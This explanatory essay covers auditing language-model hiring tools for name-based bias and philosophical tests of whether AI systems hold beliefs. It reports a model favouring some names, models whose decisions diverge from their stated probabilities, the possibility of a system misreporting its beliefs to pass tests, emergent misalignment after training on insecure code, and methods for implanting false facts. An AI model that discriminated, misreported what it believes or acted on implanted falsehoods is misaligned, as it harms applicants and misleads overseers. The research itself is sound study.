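The two studies' results conflict on whether word scores predict individual decisions. In Bai and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7. However, the model did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word choices were part of the context when it made the decision, and it may have continued the pattern. Jia and colleagues also say in their summary that stronger associations predict discriminatory choices,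 but in their detailed results, higher word scores went with much lower odds of a stereotypical decision. They suggest that strong stereotypes trigger the models' safety training and subtler ones don't. They didn't test this explanation, and a mistake in coding one of the variables would produce the same pattern.

### Simulated people

Li and colleagues tested models' decisions by having them play characters. The model first invented a person from a given group, with a name, a background and a personality. It then made a decision as that person, such as whether to leave home after a flood warning. The researchers created 100 characters per group for each of the 12 cases.

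Li and colleagues measured bias as the highest decision rate among the groups minus the lowest, called the demographic parity difference. In the protest situation, 99 of GPT-4o's 100 Asian characters followed the advice to stay away, while none of the Black or Native American characters did, so the difference was 0.99. Even without bias, the difference is rarely zero, because it compares the two most extreme groups. If six groups of 100 characters all decided by tossing coins, the gap would average about 13 percentage points. The researchers therefore simulated groups with equal underlying rates and counted a gap as significant only if it was larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

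The table gives the number of cases with significant bias for four OpenAI models, with the mean difference across all 12 cases in brackets.

| Model | When asked directly | When acting as a character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 (0.808) | 2 of 12 (0.069) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 (0.741) | 10 of 12 (0.549) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 (0.000) | 9 of 12 (0.513) |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 (0.083) | 11 of 12 (0.549) |

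GPT-4o's mean of 0.083 when asked directly comes from one case with a difference of 1 and eleven with a difference of 0. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 and Mixtral-8x7B, and found little bias when they asked these models directly but significant bias in many of the simulations. Most of GPT-3's characters in the simulations made the same choice whatever their group or situation, so the model was probably making little use of the descriptions, and its low score doesn't mean that it was fair.

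The set-up may itself invite stereotypes. When the model invented a character for the flood situation, the prompt asked how likely this person would be to evacuate and gave only one fact about them, their group. GPT-4o's gender and race gaps in the flood situation disappeared when Li and colleagues left out that question or the whole description. A group label alone may have little effect in other settings too. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reports that giving three models a gender and an ethnicity barely changed their answers to a questionnaire about gender and diversity.

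The simulations are therefore good evidence of how a model portrays imagined people. These portrayals matter if a city uses simulated residents to plan its flood warnings, or if a personal assistant guesses what its user would want. But a novelist can write a stereotypical character without treating real people unfairly, and a model that plays a cautious Asian protester may still judge Asian applicants fairly.

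More recent models show similar patterns. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li et al., 2026) collected 506 cases in which GPT-5.4, playing characters in everyday situations, behaved significantly differently depending on the character's group. For example, every non-binary character made their own name tag rather than take a printed one. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice. The researchers repeated 306 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups ranked in the same order more than 90% of the time.

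These figures don't measure how common such differences are. The researchers were looking for biased cases, so when a situation showed no gap, they rewrote it up to three times, and they didn't adjust their significance tests for the extra attempts.

### Paired tests and chance

The paired CVs avoid both problems. The model doesn't play the applicant, and the auditor wrote the CVs herself, so the two in each pair are identical apart from the name.

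Her six-point gap comes entirely from the 120 pairs that got different answers, 90 of which favoured the A-named CV and 30 the B-named one. If neither group had an advantage, each of these 120 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and she would expect about 60 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

(90 − 30)² / (90 + 30) = 3,600 / 120 = 30

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of audits, and a value of 30 or more in fewer than one in ten million. The auditor can therefore be confident that the gap is not due to chance, but less certain of its size. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 8 points.

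The statistic grows with the number of pairs as well as the size of the bias, so a large value can come from a small bias. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White-coded name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black-coded name in 443. The gap was only 2.12 percentage points, but the statistic was about 186 because there were so many pairs. The gap was still larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among employers at 108 large US firms.

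The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used each job advert for four pairs, so an unusual advert could affect all four. They allowed for this by repeatedly resampling whole adverts and recalculating the gap, which didn't change their main conclusions. The auditor should resample basic CVs in the same way if she built her 1,000 pairs from a few dozen of them. If she used only one A name and one B name, her result may reflect those two names more than the groups.

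Testing many models also makes a false positive more likely, since about one unbiased model in twenty will appear biased at the usual 5% threshold. When Gao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to account for testing fourteen models, two small gaps in favour of Black-coded names were no longer significant.

McNemar's test can also miss name effects that cancel out. If the 120 pairs had split 60–60, the gap and the statistic would both be zero, yet 120 applicants might have lost an interview because of their names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) calls this symmetric instability and finds it in model-written CV summaries, which describe the same facts more or less favourably depending on the name but don't consistently favour any group.

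To detect symmetric instability, the auditor needs to know how often the tool's answer changes when the input stays the same. She can measure this by submitting each CV twice under the same name. If about 120 in 1,000 get different answers, randomness could explain the number of split pairs in her audit, but not why they split 90–30.

### What causes the gap

The auditor now has good evidence that the hiring tool is biased, in the sense that it treats people differently without justification. She changed only the names, so the names must have caused the difference. But the B names may suggest a social class or an age as well as a group, or they may be rare in the training text, much as they were unfamiliar to the human recruiter. She could test whether rarity matters by adding rare A names and common B names. If the rare A names also lost interviews, rarity would explain at least part of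 the gap.

She could also run the test again with neutral instructions, in case the firm's request for people who "fit in" is causing the gap. If the gap disappeared, she would know that the bias depends on how the firm uses the model. If it remained, the bias would more likely come from the model itself, but she couldn't tell whether it came from the text the model was first trained on or from post-training.

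Neither check would show whether the model represents B-named applicants as weaker employees or just responds to their names, so deciding whether the bias is a belief requires a different kind of evidence.

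## How to decide whether a system with fixed parameters can hold beliefs

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and therefore about what counts as evidence of one. Suppose a judge wants to know whether the hiring tool believes that B-named applicants make weaker employees. She could ask whether attributing that belief helps her predict what the tool does, whether the tool has the dispositions of a believer, or whether something inside it represents the claim and guides its output. She could also side with sceptics, who think none of this would amount to belief. Fixed parameters raise a further problem, because we expect believers to change their minds when the evidence changes.

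### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system believes something if attributing that belief to it, along with suitable desires, lets us predict its behaviour well enough. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett later called this way of understanding a system the "intentional stance". David Lewis proposed a different version, in which the interpreter may use every physical fact about a person, including facts about the brain (Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*).

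Beckmann and Butlin describe how Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models. Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to it. They find it in the instance, not the model as a whole. The desires they attribute are to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals the prompt adds. This approach is useful in practice. If a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a cake recipe, it lets anyone predict that the chatbot will leave out the almonds, which nobody could do by working through billions of parameters by hand.

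An interpretationist can avoid attributing beliefs to too many systems by counting an attribution as justified only if it predicts something that simpler descriptions miss. For example, we could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but this adds nothing, because a one-line description of the switch predicts everything the thermostat does.

That is a hard test for the hiring tool. Suppose the judge knows what the tool decided about each A-named CV and has to guess what it decided about the matching B-named one. The two decisions were the same in 430 of the 520 pairs where the A-named CV got an interview, and in 450 of the 480 where it did not. Her best guess is therefore always the same decision, which is right for 880 of the 1,000 pairs, and attributing a belief about B-named people to the tool would not change any of her guesses. It would lead her to expect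 fewer interviews for the B group overall, but so would the simpler statement that a B name slightly lowers the chance of an interview. The attribution would be more useful if it also predicted other behaviour, such as the tool suggesting closer supervision for B-named recruits.

### Belief as a set of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* extends his dispositional account of belief from Juliet to machines. On this account, the brain states or mental architecture underlying the dispositions don't matter. He imagines an alien that recoils from a picture of plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say that the alien believes they are hideous, without asking how its brain works. If we reserved "belief" for creatures built like us, we would need a second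 word for the alien's state and a third, which we would use most, for what the two states have in common.

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that this is unscientific, because a science of belief should describe the architecture that produces the dispositions. Schwitzgebel does not object to studying that architecture, but he thinks the result would be a science of how humans, or perhaps mammals, believe things, and a poor basis for ruling out belief in anything built differently.

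Some of the dispositions he has in mind are conscious, such as feeling surprised when a belief turns out to be false. He therefore thinks that a system with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case. Since he expects no agreement soon on whether AI systems are conscious, he proposes a substitute called belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that P if:

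- it consistently affirms P when someone asks about it;
- it often produces P, or text that fits with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what obviously follows from P;
- it commonly draws conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to its output;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

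The models he tried in March 2025 often failed. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded it was cobalt. Models did much better with common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models may well get the elements right, but a model can meet the conditions for believing one claim and not another, so anyone judging whether it holds beliefs has to check each claim separately.

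If the hiring tool denies that B-named applicants make weaker employees, as it very probably would, it fails the first and third conditions for believing* that they do. But its recommendations don't fit well with a belief* in equality either, so it is an in-between case, like Juliet.

Chalmers similarly uses the term "quasi-belief" to let people discuss what a model seems to believe without first settling whether it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has actual beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. How urgent this is depends on why the judge is asking. Belief* is enough if she wants to predict the tool's next thousand recommendations, but it may not be enough if she wants to know whether to blame the tool.

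### Belief as an internal representation

On a third view, a believer needs an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. The state must carry information about the world and help cause the system's behaviour. It must take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, and its structure must mirror the structure of what it represents. The state must also have arisen through selection, such as evolution or training. They argue that language models meet all five conditions.

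One of their main examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The researchers never described the rules or the board to the model, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained probes, small separate programs that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

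A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity. According to Chalmers, when they replaced the pattern for a black disc on a square with the pattern for a white one, the model chose moves that suited a white disc. This is much better evidence of representation than the probe alone.

Chalmers makes two further distinctions that matter for bias. The first is between finding the concepts in a claim and finding the claim itself. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The second is between representing a claim and believing it. An AI system might represent people in some group often being denied loans as a fact or as a goal. Similarly, if "B name" and "weak employee" were both active while the hiring tool read a CV, the tool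 might be representing the stereotype as true, as something other people think, or as something to avoid.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to count as one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The model's representations should usually be right about things we would expect it to know. They should also be consistent, so if the model represents a claim as true, it should represent the claim's denial as false. They should mark truth in the same way across different subjects, and the model should use them to produce its output. The accuracy standard applies to the representations as a whole, so a model can meet it and still have a prejudice. General accuracy is needed because we can call a particular representation a mistake only if the others are mostly right, just as a fuel gauge has to be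 right most of the time before we can call one of its readings a mistake.

A representation found in one test may not show up in another. Researchers edited a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that tools for examining a model's internal workings cannot identify its beliefs without evidence from behaviour.

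Defenders of the representational view can accept this. Goldstein and Levinstein already require both representations and stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence on those dispositions is inconclusive. A judge who adopts this criterion therefore needs both kinds of evidence about the hiring tool, and the auditor's table provides only one.

### The sceptical view

Shanahan objects that the bare model captures only which words tend to follow which. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, examine a related view. Bibliotechnists compare models to libraries, printing presses and photocopiers, which pass on information without believing any of it. On this view, a model's sentences have meaning only because people wrote the text they derive from. This explains how a model could produce a useful paragraph about employment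 law without having any opinion on it.

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism up to a point, but they think it faces a problem when a model uses a new name for a new thing. Suppose the hiring tool calls an unexplained year in someone's CV "the Leeds gap" and uses the label throughout its report. Nobody had used that name for that year before, so the tool can't have copied its meaning from anyone. The label also picked out that year before the recruiter opened the report, which counts against a sceptic's reply that she supplies the meaning when she reads it.

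Goldstein and Levinstein reply to three other sceptical arguments: that models have no contact with the world except through text, that they are trained only to predict words, and that they rely on memorisation and shortcuts. The Othello model is good evidence against the last two, because there are far too many possible games to memorise, and the model came to represent the board although its training rewarded only the prediction of moves. It is weaker evidence against the first, because a list of moves fully determines the state of the board, while a CV leaves out nearly everything about the applicant. Chalmers suggests that a model's words might get their connection to the world from the people whose language it learned.

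*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also criticises attempts to debunk claims about models' minds. It supports attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models more readily than consciousness, which it treats as more demanding.

The sceptics are still right that the hiring tool has little chance to detect its mistakes. It receives no data on how the people it recommended did at work, or how the people it turned down did elsewhere. Even if it received that data, its parameters would stay the same.

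### The argument from fixed parameters

The objection from fixed parameters runs as follows:

1. Beliefs are states that a believer revises in response to evidence.
2. A deployed model's parameters do not change in response to evidence.
3. Therefore, a deployed model has no beliefs.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that a model's beliefs consist entirely in its parameters. Chalmers gives us a reason to doubt this by distinguishing standing beliefs from active judgments. A person has a standing belief, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, even while asleep, whereas she makes a judgment at a particular time. In a neural network, he suggests, the weights would encode the standing beliefs and the current activity would encode the judgments. That activity changes with every token, so fixed parameters don't prevent a model from revising its judgments.

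The first premise is too strong if it means that believers always revise their beliefs when they should, since superstitions and many other ordinary beliefs resist evidence. A weaker version requires only that a believer can respond to some evidence. The revision also need not last. For example, a woman who can no longer form new memories might believe that her bank is on the High Street. When her son tells her it has closed, she accepts this, but ten minutes later she sets off for the bank again. It seems natural to say that she believed her son for a few minutes and that she also has an old belief that he cannot permanently correct.

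The second premise is true of ordinary use, but it matters less than it seems to. The parameters determine how the model responds to its context, so keeping them fixed means keeping a rule fixed, and a fixed rule can produce changing degrees of belief. A degree of belief is how probable an agent takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent's degree of belief that an applicant has managed a team is 0.30. The agent then reads a reference that is four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the new degree of belief:

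(0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) = 1.20 / 1.90 ≈ 0.63

A second, independent reference of the same strength would raise the degree of belief to about 0.87. If the second reference pointed just as strongly the other way, the degree of belief would fall back to 0.30. The agent would then have changed its mind twice while using the same rule.

A system with fixed parameters can still apply Bayes' rule to new evidence, so fixed parameters don't rule beliefs out. But applying the rule isn't enough to show that a system has beliefs, because a spreadsheet can do it and nobody thinks spreadsheets have beliefs. Whether a language model responds to evidence is a separate question.

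*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) measured how much the probability of answering "Yes" to yes-or-no questions changed when ten models with public parameters were given relevant documents. Larger models generally shifted less. The average change per question, regardless of direction, was 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.0074, less than one percentage point, for Llama-3.1-70B.

An agent that is already nearly certain should hardly move, so the larger model may not have been ignoring the evidence. If an agent's degree of belief is 0.99 and it receives evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.9975, a shift almost exactly equal to Llama's average of 0.0075. A large shift isn't always a good sign, since a gullible model would also move a lot. To tell stubbornness from good judgment, we need to know how confident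 the model was beforehand and how strong the documents were.

### When the conversation ends

A better reply for the objector is that any revision is lost when the conversation ends. Even if the model revises its judgment from 0.30 to 0.63, a new run without the reference starts again at 0.30. An auditor could show the hiring tool that it had favoured the A-named CV in 90 pairs and the B-named one in only 30. Even if the tool agreed that this was unfair and promised to ignore names, B-named applicants would do no better the next day.

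This reply refutes the claim that the model has learned something lasting. It doesn't rule out a belief during the conversation, because a belief can last only ten minutes. But the gap between 52% and 46% comes from a standing tendency, which no single conversation can correct. If that tendency is a belief, it resembles the woman's belief about her bank.

Stored memory can carry a revision from one run to the next. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) studied agents with frozen parameters that started each run with a fresh context, so lasting improvement had to come from material they had written for themselves. It measured how much experience improved their performance on new tasks, relative to the resources used for learning. The hiring tool could write a note, "check that unfamiliar names are not lowering my ratings", which its software would add to every later context. The note would still have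 to affect the recommendation, and *Agent Plasticity* mentions agents that have relevant material but don't use it.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends the view that a language agent's notes can be among its beliefs, though a sceptic might say that the agent only consults them. Some philosophers think that believers reason in an internal "language of thought", and *AI Wellbeing* argues that a language agent meets this requirement because its language of thought is English. If so, a note that the agent regularly uses in its reasoning might be part of what it believes, but one that nobody ever loads into its context would not be.

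Retraining changes a system's parameters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites work by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, who used further training to give models new "beliefs". Many of these behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world were brittle.

But parameters can change without the model responding to evidence. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then expressed hostile views about humans and recommended violence when asked unrelated questions. Insecure code is not evidence for any of those views. Retraining the hiring tool might similarly change its recommendations without giving it any reason to think differently about B-named people. The objector's second premise would then be false,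 but the tool would still not be revising its beliefs in the way the first premise requires.

### Does a mind have to keep learning?

Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that the lack of continual learning is a much deeper problem. He starts from the idea that a scientific theory of consciousness must be falsifiable. Tests of such a theory compare what it predicts from a system's internal workings with what we infer from the system's behaviour.

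Suppose we replace a language model with a gigantic lookup table that gives the same output as the model for every input. The behaviour is the same, so we would infer the same about its consciousness. If a theory counts the model as conscious but not the table, its prediction changes while the evidence stays the same, and Hoel concludes that the theory is false. If a theory classifies both the same way, it depends only on behaviour, so behaviour could never refute it, and Hoel rejects it as trivial. He concludes that no acceptable theory counts a deployed model as conscious.

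Hoel thinks people may escape this argument because they keep learning. A fixed table cannot stand in for a system that will answer the same question differently tomorrow because of what happened today. He doesn't count a model's learning within a conversation, because the program feeds the whole conversation back into the model as input, and the model always produces the same probabilities for the same conversation. He therefore treats the transcript as an external memory.

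Hoel's argument depends on the disputed assumption that any test must count two systems with the same behaviour as equally conscious. He considers testing theories only on humans instead, but thinks this would leave us with no reason to consider language models conscious in the first place. He also presents continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so adding it to a model would not show that the model is conscious.

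Even if he is right, his conclusion is about consciousness. It matters to someone who, like Schwitzgebel, thinks that full belief involves conscious experience, but it is irrelevant to belief*. In the Bayesian example, the same input always produces the same probabilities, but that doesn't matter either, because an ideal reasoner with the same starting point and evidence would also always reach the same conclusion.

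### Which "AI" would hold the belief?

A standing belief about B-named people would presumably be stored in the parameters, but that doesn't mean the parameters hold the belief. A person's belief about Paris is stored in her brain, but we say that she believes it, not that her synapses do. Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman all deny that the model as a whole is the believer. After all, the same parameters can produce a bigot's lines in a play and then a fair-minded guide to recruitment.

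An instance is a better candidate for holding a belief that forms during a conversation. The instance can persist even if the software moves the conversation between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though no single computer contains it. When a conversation moves to a new server, the model usually has to rebuild its stored activity from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the same model will rebuild almost exactly the same states, so a judgment formed on one server can reappear on the next.

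An instance could also hold a general belief about B-named people while reading a single CV. The auditor's test might then have involved many short-lived believers with the same prejudice, none of which existed long enough to learn about the overall pattern.

Beckmann and Butlin offer two ways of attributing beliefs to a persona. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins when the persona changes substantially during a conversation. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona, wherever that persona appears. On the second view, the hiring tool would have a single believer across all 2,000 runs if they all involved the same persona.

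There is some evidence that personas depend on identifiable internal states. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, then altered the model's stored activity from its earlier turns without changing the transcript. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered model always called itself a "language model". They describe this experiment as preliminary.

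The model-persona view has two main difficulties. Instances of a persona in separate conversations share no memories, so one "mind" could believe a claim in one conversation and its denial in another. The view also requires personas to have fairly clear boundaries, and researchers have not yet shown that they do. Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled the choice between this view, the instance-persona view and the simpler view that the instance is the believer.

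A role that a firm assigns in its instructions may not be a persona in this sense. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin. According to Beckmann and Butlin, these roles left the models' internal representations of what is true largely intact, even when the performance was convincing. These representations changed more broadly under emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as training on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. If this also holds for present-day roles, telling the tool to act as a hiring manager probably changes what it says more than what it represents as true. Any belief about B-named people would then more likely belong to the underlying assistant persona than to the hiring manager.

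If a belief depends on stored notes or on the firm's instructions, the whole product is the best candidate for the holder of that belief. *Agent Plasticity* treats the ability to learn from experience as a property of an agent under a particular learning set-up, not of the underlying model. If two firms used the same model with different notes, one product might revise a belief that the other kept.

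### What to settle before testing

"Does the AI believe that B-named applicants are weaker?" is therefore not yet a question that anyone can test. The judge first has to choose a criterion of belief, a bearer (the thing that would hold the belief) and a period over which it would hold it. She should choose them before she sees the results, or she could pick whichever combination gives the answer she wants. Here are three of the possible combinations:

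| Criterion | Bearer | Period | What would support a belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief* | One instance | A single conversation | The instance affirms the claim, draws conclusions from it and keeps to it until it receives evidence against it |
| Internal representation | The assistant persona | From one version of the model to the next | The same internal state marks the claim as true in many conversations and affects the recommendations |
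| Interpretation | The product, including its memory | Three months of use | Attributing the belief predicts recommendations, reports and notes better than a simple name effect does |

Suppose the tool treats B-named applicants as equally good when it is given the evidence, but treats them worse again the next morning. Within a single conversation, it has responded to the evidence as a believer should, but over three months it has learned nothing. Whoever is assessing it over the longer period has to decide whether the remaining bias is a stubborn belief or only a habit.

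## How to test whether a system acts on a belief

A stubborn belief and a habit can lead to the same recommendations, but a belief should also affect other things the system does. If the hiring tool believes that an applicant is unlikely to succeed in the job, it should give a low estimate when asked about her chances, turn down a bet on her success, and suggest closer supervision if the firm hires her anyway. If a strong reference then raises its estimate, its recommendation should change too. A habit of marking down B names might affect only the recommendation.

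If a system acts on a belief rather than only stating it, a single internal state should predict its answers, choices and bets, and changing that state should change what the system does.

### What a coherent agent would do

Suppose the firm's instructions say that missing a good applicant is twice as bad as interviewing a poor one (a false alarm). Let p be the tool's estimate of the probability that an applicant would succeed. Rejecting her has an expected cost of 2p, because the mistake costs 2 and happens with probability p. Interviewing her has an expected cost of 1 − p. The tool should therefore recommend an interview if

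2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3.

A bet that wins 2 points if she succeeds and loses 1 point if she doesn't has the same threshold. More generally, if a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). It falls to 20% when a miss is four times as bad, and to 5% when it is nineteen times as bad.

Suppose the tool gives an applicant a 60% chance of success but doesn't recommend her. By its own estimate, rejecting her costs 1.2 on average and interviewing her costs 0.4, so the tool is incoherent. Its decision may depend on a lower estimate than the one it reports, or it may be ignoring the costs in the instructions. Refusing the bet would be weaker evidence of incoherence, because a risk-averse agent might turn down a favourable bet.

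We often don't know how much a system weighs each kind of mistake, but *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions we can still test. An agent's behaviour should meet both if the agent honestly reports its degree of belief and roughly pursues goals, even if its choices are partly random.

The first condition is that the stated probability should include everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose the tool gives 100 applicants the same 60% chance and recommends 70 of them, and those 70 later do better than the other 30. Its decisions must have reflected something about the applicants that the 60% left out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the agent should shift towards actions that make more sense if the outcome is going to happen. Both conditions are necessary, since a system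 that picked its probabilities and decisions at random would meet the first.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate runs, so that neither answer could influence the other. In all 16 combinations of model and problem, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out. Adding Llama's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% on average, compared with 5 or 6% for the other models. The models' decisions generally shifted in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, with one clear exception, Llama on fever.

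Passing both tests would not prove that a system holds the belief it reports because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### One hidden number and sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a model's degree of belief as a hidden number, z, which each answer reflects imperfectly. It tests how well z alone predicts the model's answers.

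Smolin and Wilder studied 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. For each case, they collected 16 kinds of output from nine models. Three were judgments of how likely the claim was: a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came with no further guidance. For the other 12, the instructions gave a probability above which to act, how much worse one mistake was than the other, or the terms of a bet. Each framing came in four versions, corresponding to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, so at each threshold a coherent,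 risk-neutral agent would decide the same way in all three framings.

The formula that links a decision to the hidden belief is

logit Pr(act) = α + β·logit(z)

Pr(act) is the probability that the model decides to act. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief. Together, α and β determine the switching point, where the model is as likely to act as not.

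For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 4, the switching point is z = 1/3. The model acts about 6% of the time when z is 0.2 and 99% of the time when z is 0.6. If β were only 0.5 and the switching point stayed the same, the model would act 41% of the time at 0.2 and 63% of the time at 0.6. Its belief would then be much less useful for predicting what it does.

Smolin and Wilder kept the formula simple because a complicated enough one could encode any behaviour in a single number, and a good fit would then mean nothing. They therefore required that a higher z always make action more likely. They also tried two hidden numbers instead of one, and more flexible curves, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

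To test the idea, the researchers hid the 13 decisions, estimated z from the three probability judgments and predicted the decisions. They then hid the judgments and predicted them from the decisions in the same way. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Concordance broadly rose with general capability, and the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, much higher than weaker ones. For the strongest models, a formula fitted to two domains and two framings also made accurate predictions in the third domain with the third framing. This is good evidence that the formula captured more than how the models respond to particular questions.

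For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. A stated probability may be a worse guide to what the hiring tool believes about a B-named applicant, because developers train models to be careful about social groups, while there is little to skew a model's answer about a kidney patient. This difference may reconcile the result with the finding that models can deny a bias and still act on it.

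The weaker models often set different thresholds for equivalent decisions, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another framing. In GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, these differences had largely disappeared. Smolin and Wilder think it can still be useful to attribute degrees of belief to the weaker models, because one hidden number accounts for much of the variation in their answers. The models don't convert that number into stated probabilities and decisions consistently. The same could be true of a hiring tool that gives an applicant a probability of 60% and then rejects them. To find out, we would need to check whether its decisions follow its stated probabilities across many applicants.

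A model's degree of belief can also shift as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate reasoning traces about each of 30 cases in each domain. They asked for a probability five times after each trace. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case came from differences between the traces. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same trace than from those that followed a different one. The belief therefore seems to belong partly to the instance, although different instances of a model still tended to agree. If the hiring tool rejects an applicant in one run and gives her a good chance of success in another, it may simply have reached different conclusions in the two runs.

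Smolin and Wilder claim only that beliefs are useful for predicting what models do. They say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Their prompts asked for reasoning before each answer, so a model could write down an estimate and then apply the decision rule to it. That may be a good way to act on a belief, but a hiring tool that has to answer in one word can't do it. The researchers found that z predicted the decisions, but they didn't change z to see whether the decisions would change with it.

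### Changing what a model believes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change models' beliefs directly by implanting false facts, then measured how deeply the models believed them. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the correct figure is 350°F). Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

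Researchers compared three methods of implanting a fact in a model. Prompting states the fact persuasively in the model's instructions. Mechanistic editing makes targeted changes to the parameters that link a subject to a fact. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. For each fact, the researchers mixed 40,000 such documents with the same number of ordinary web texts.

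The researchers measured belief depth in three ways. The first was generality, or whether the model used the fact when it was relevant but nobody had mentioned it. For the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The second was robustness. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, had it look for errors in a text that contained the fact, and made it debate the fact with another model for four turns. Third, they used probes to test whether the model represented the fact internally the way it represented true statements.

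| Method | Does the model use the fact? | Does it keep to the fact when challenged? | Does the fact look true to a probe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | Usually, but not to a stricter probe |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic document finetuning | Usually | Usually, unless the fact is absurd | Usually, but only the most plausible facts pass a stricter probe |

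The results for prompting show that watching what a model does isn't enough to tell whether it believes a claim. A prompted model would write code that set an oven to 450°F, as a model that believed the claim would, but it often abandoned the claim when someone argued against it. It seems to have been following an instruction to treat the claim as true. Similarly, if a firm told its hiring tool that applicants from a certain college do badly, the tool might reject them without believing the claim.

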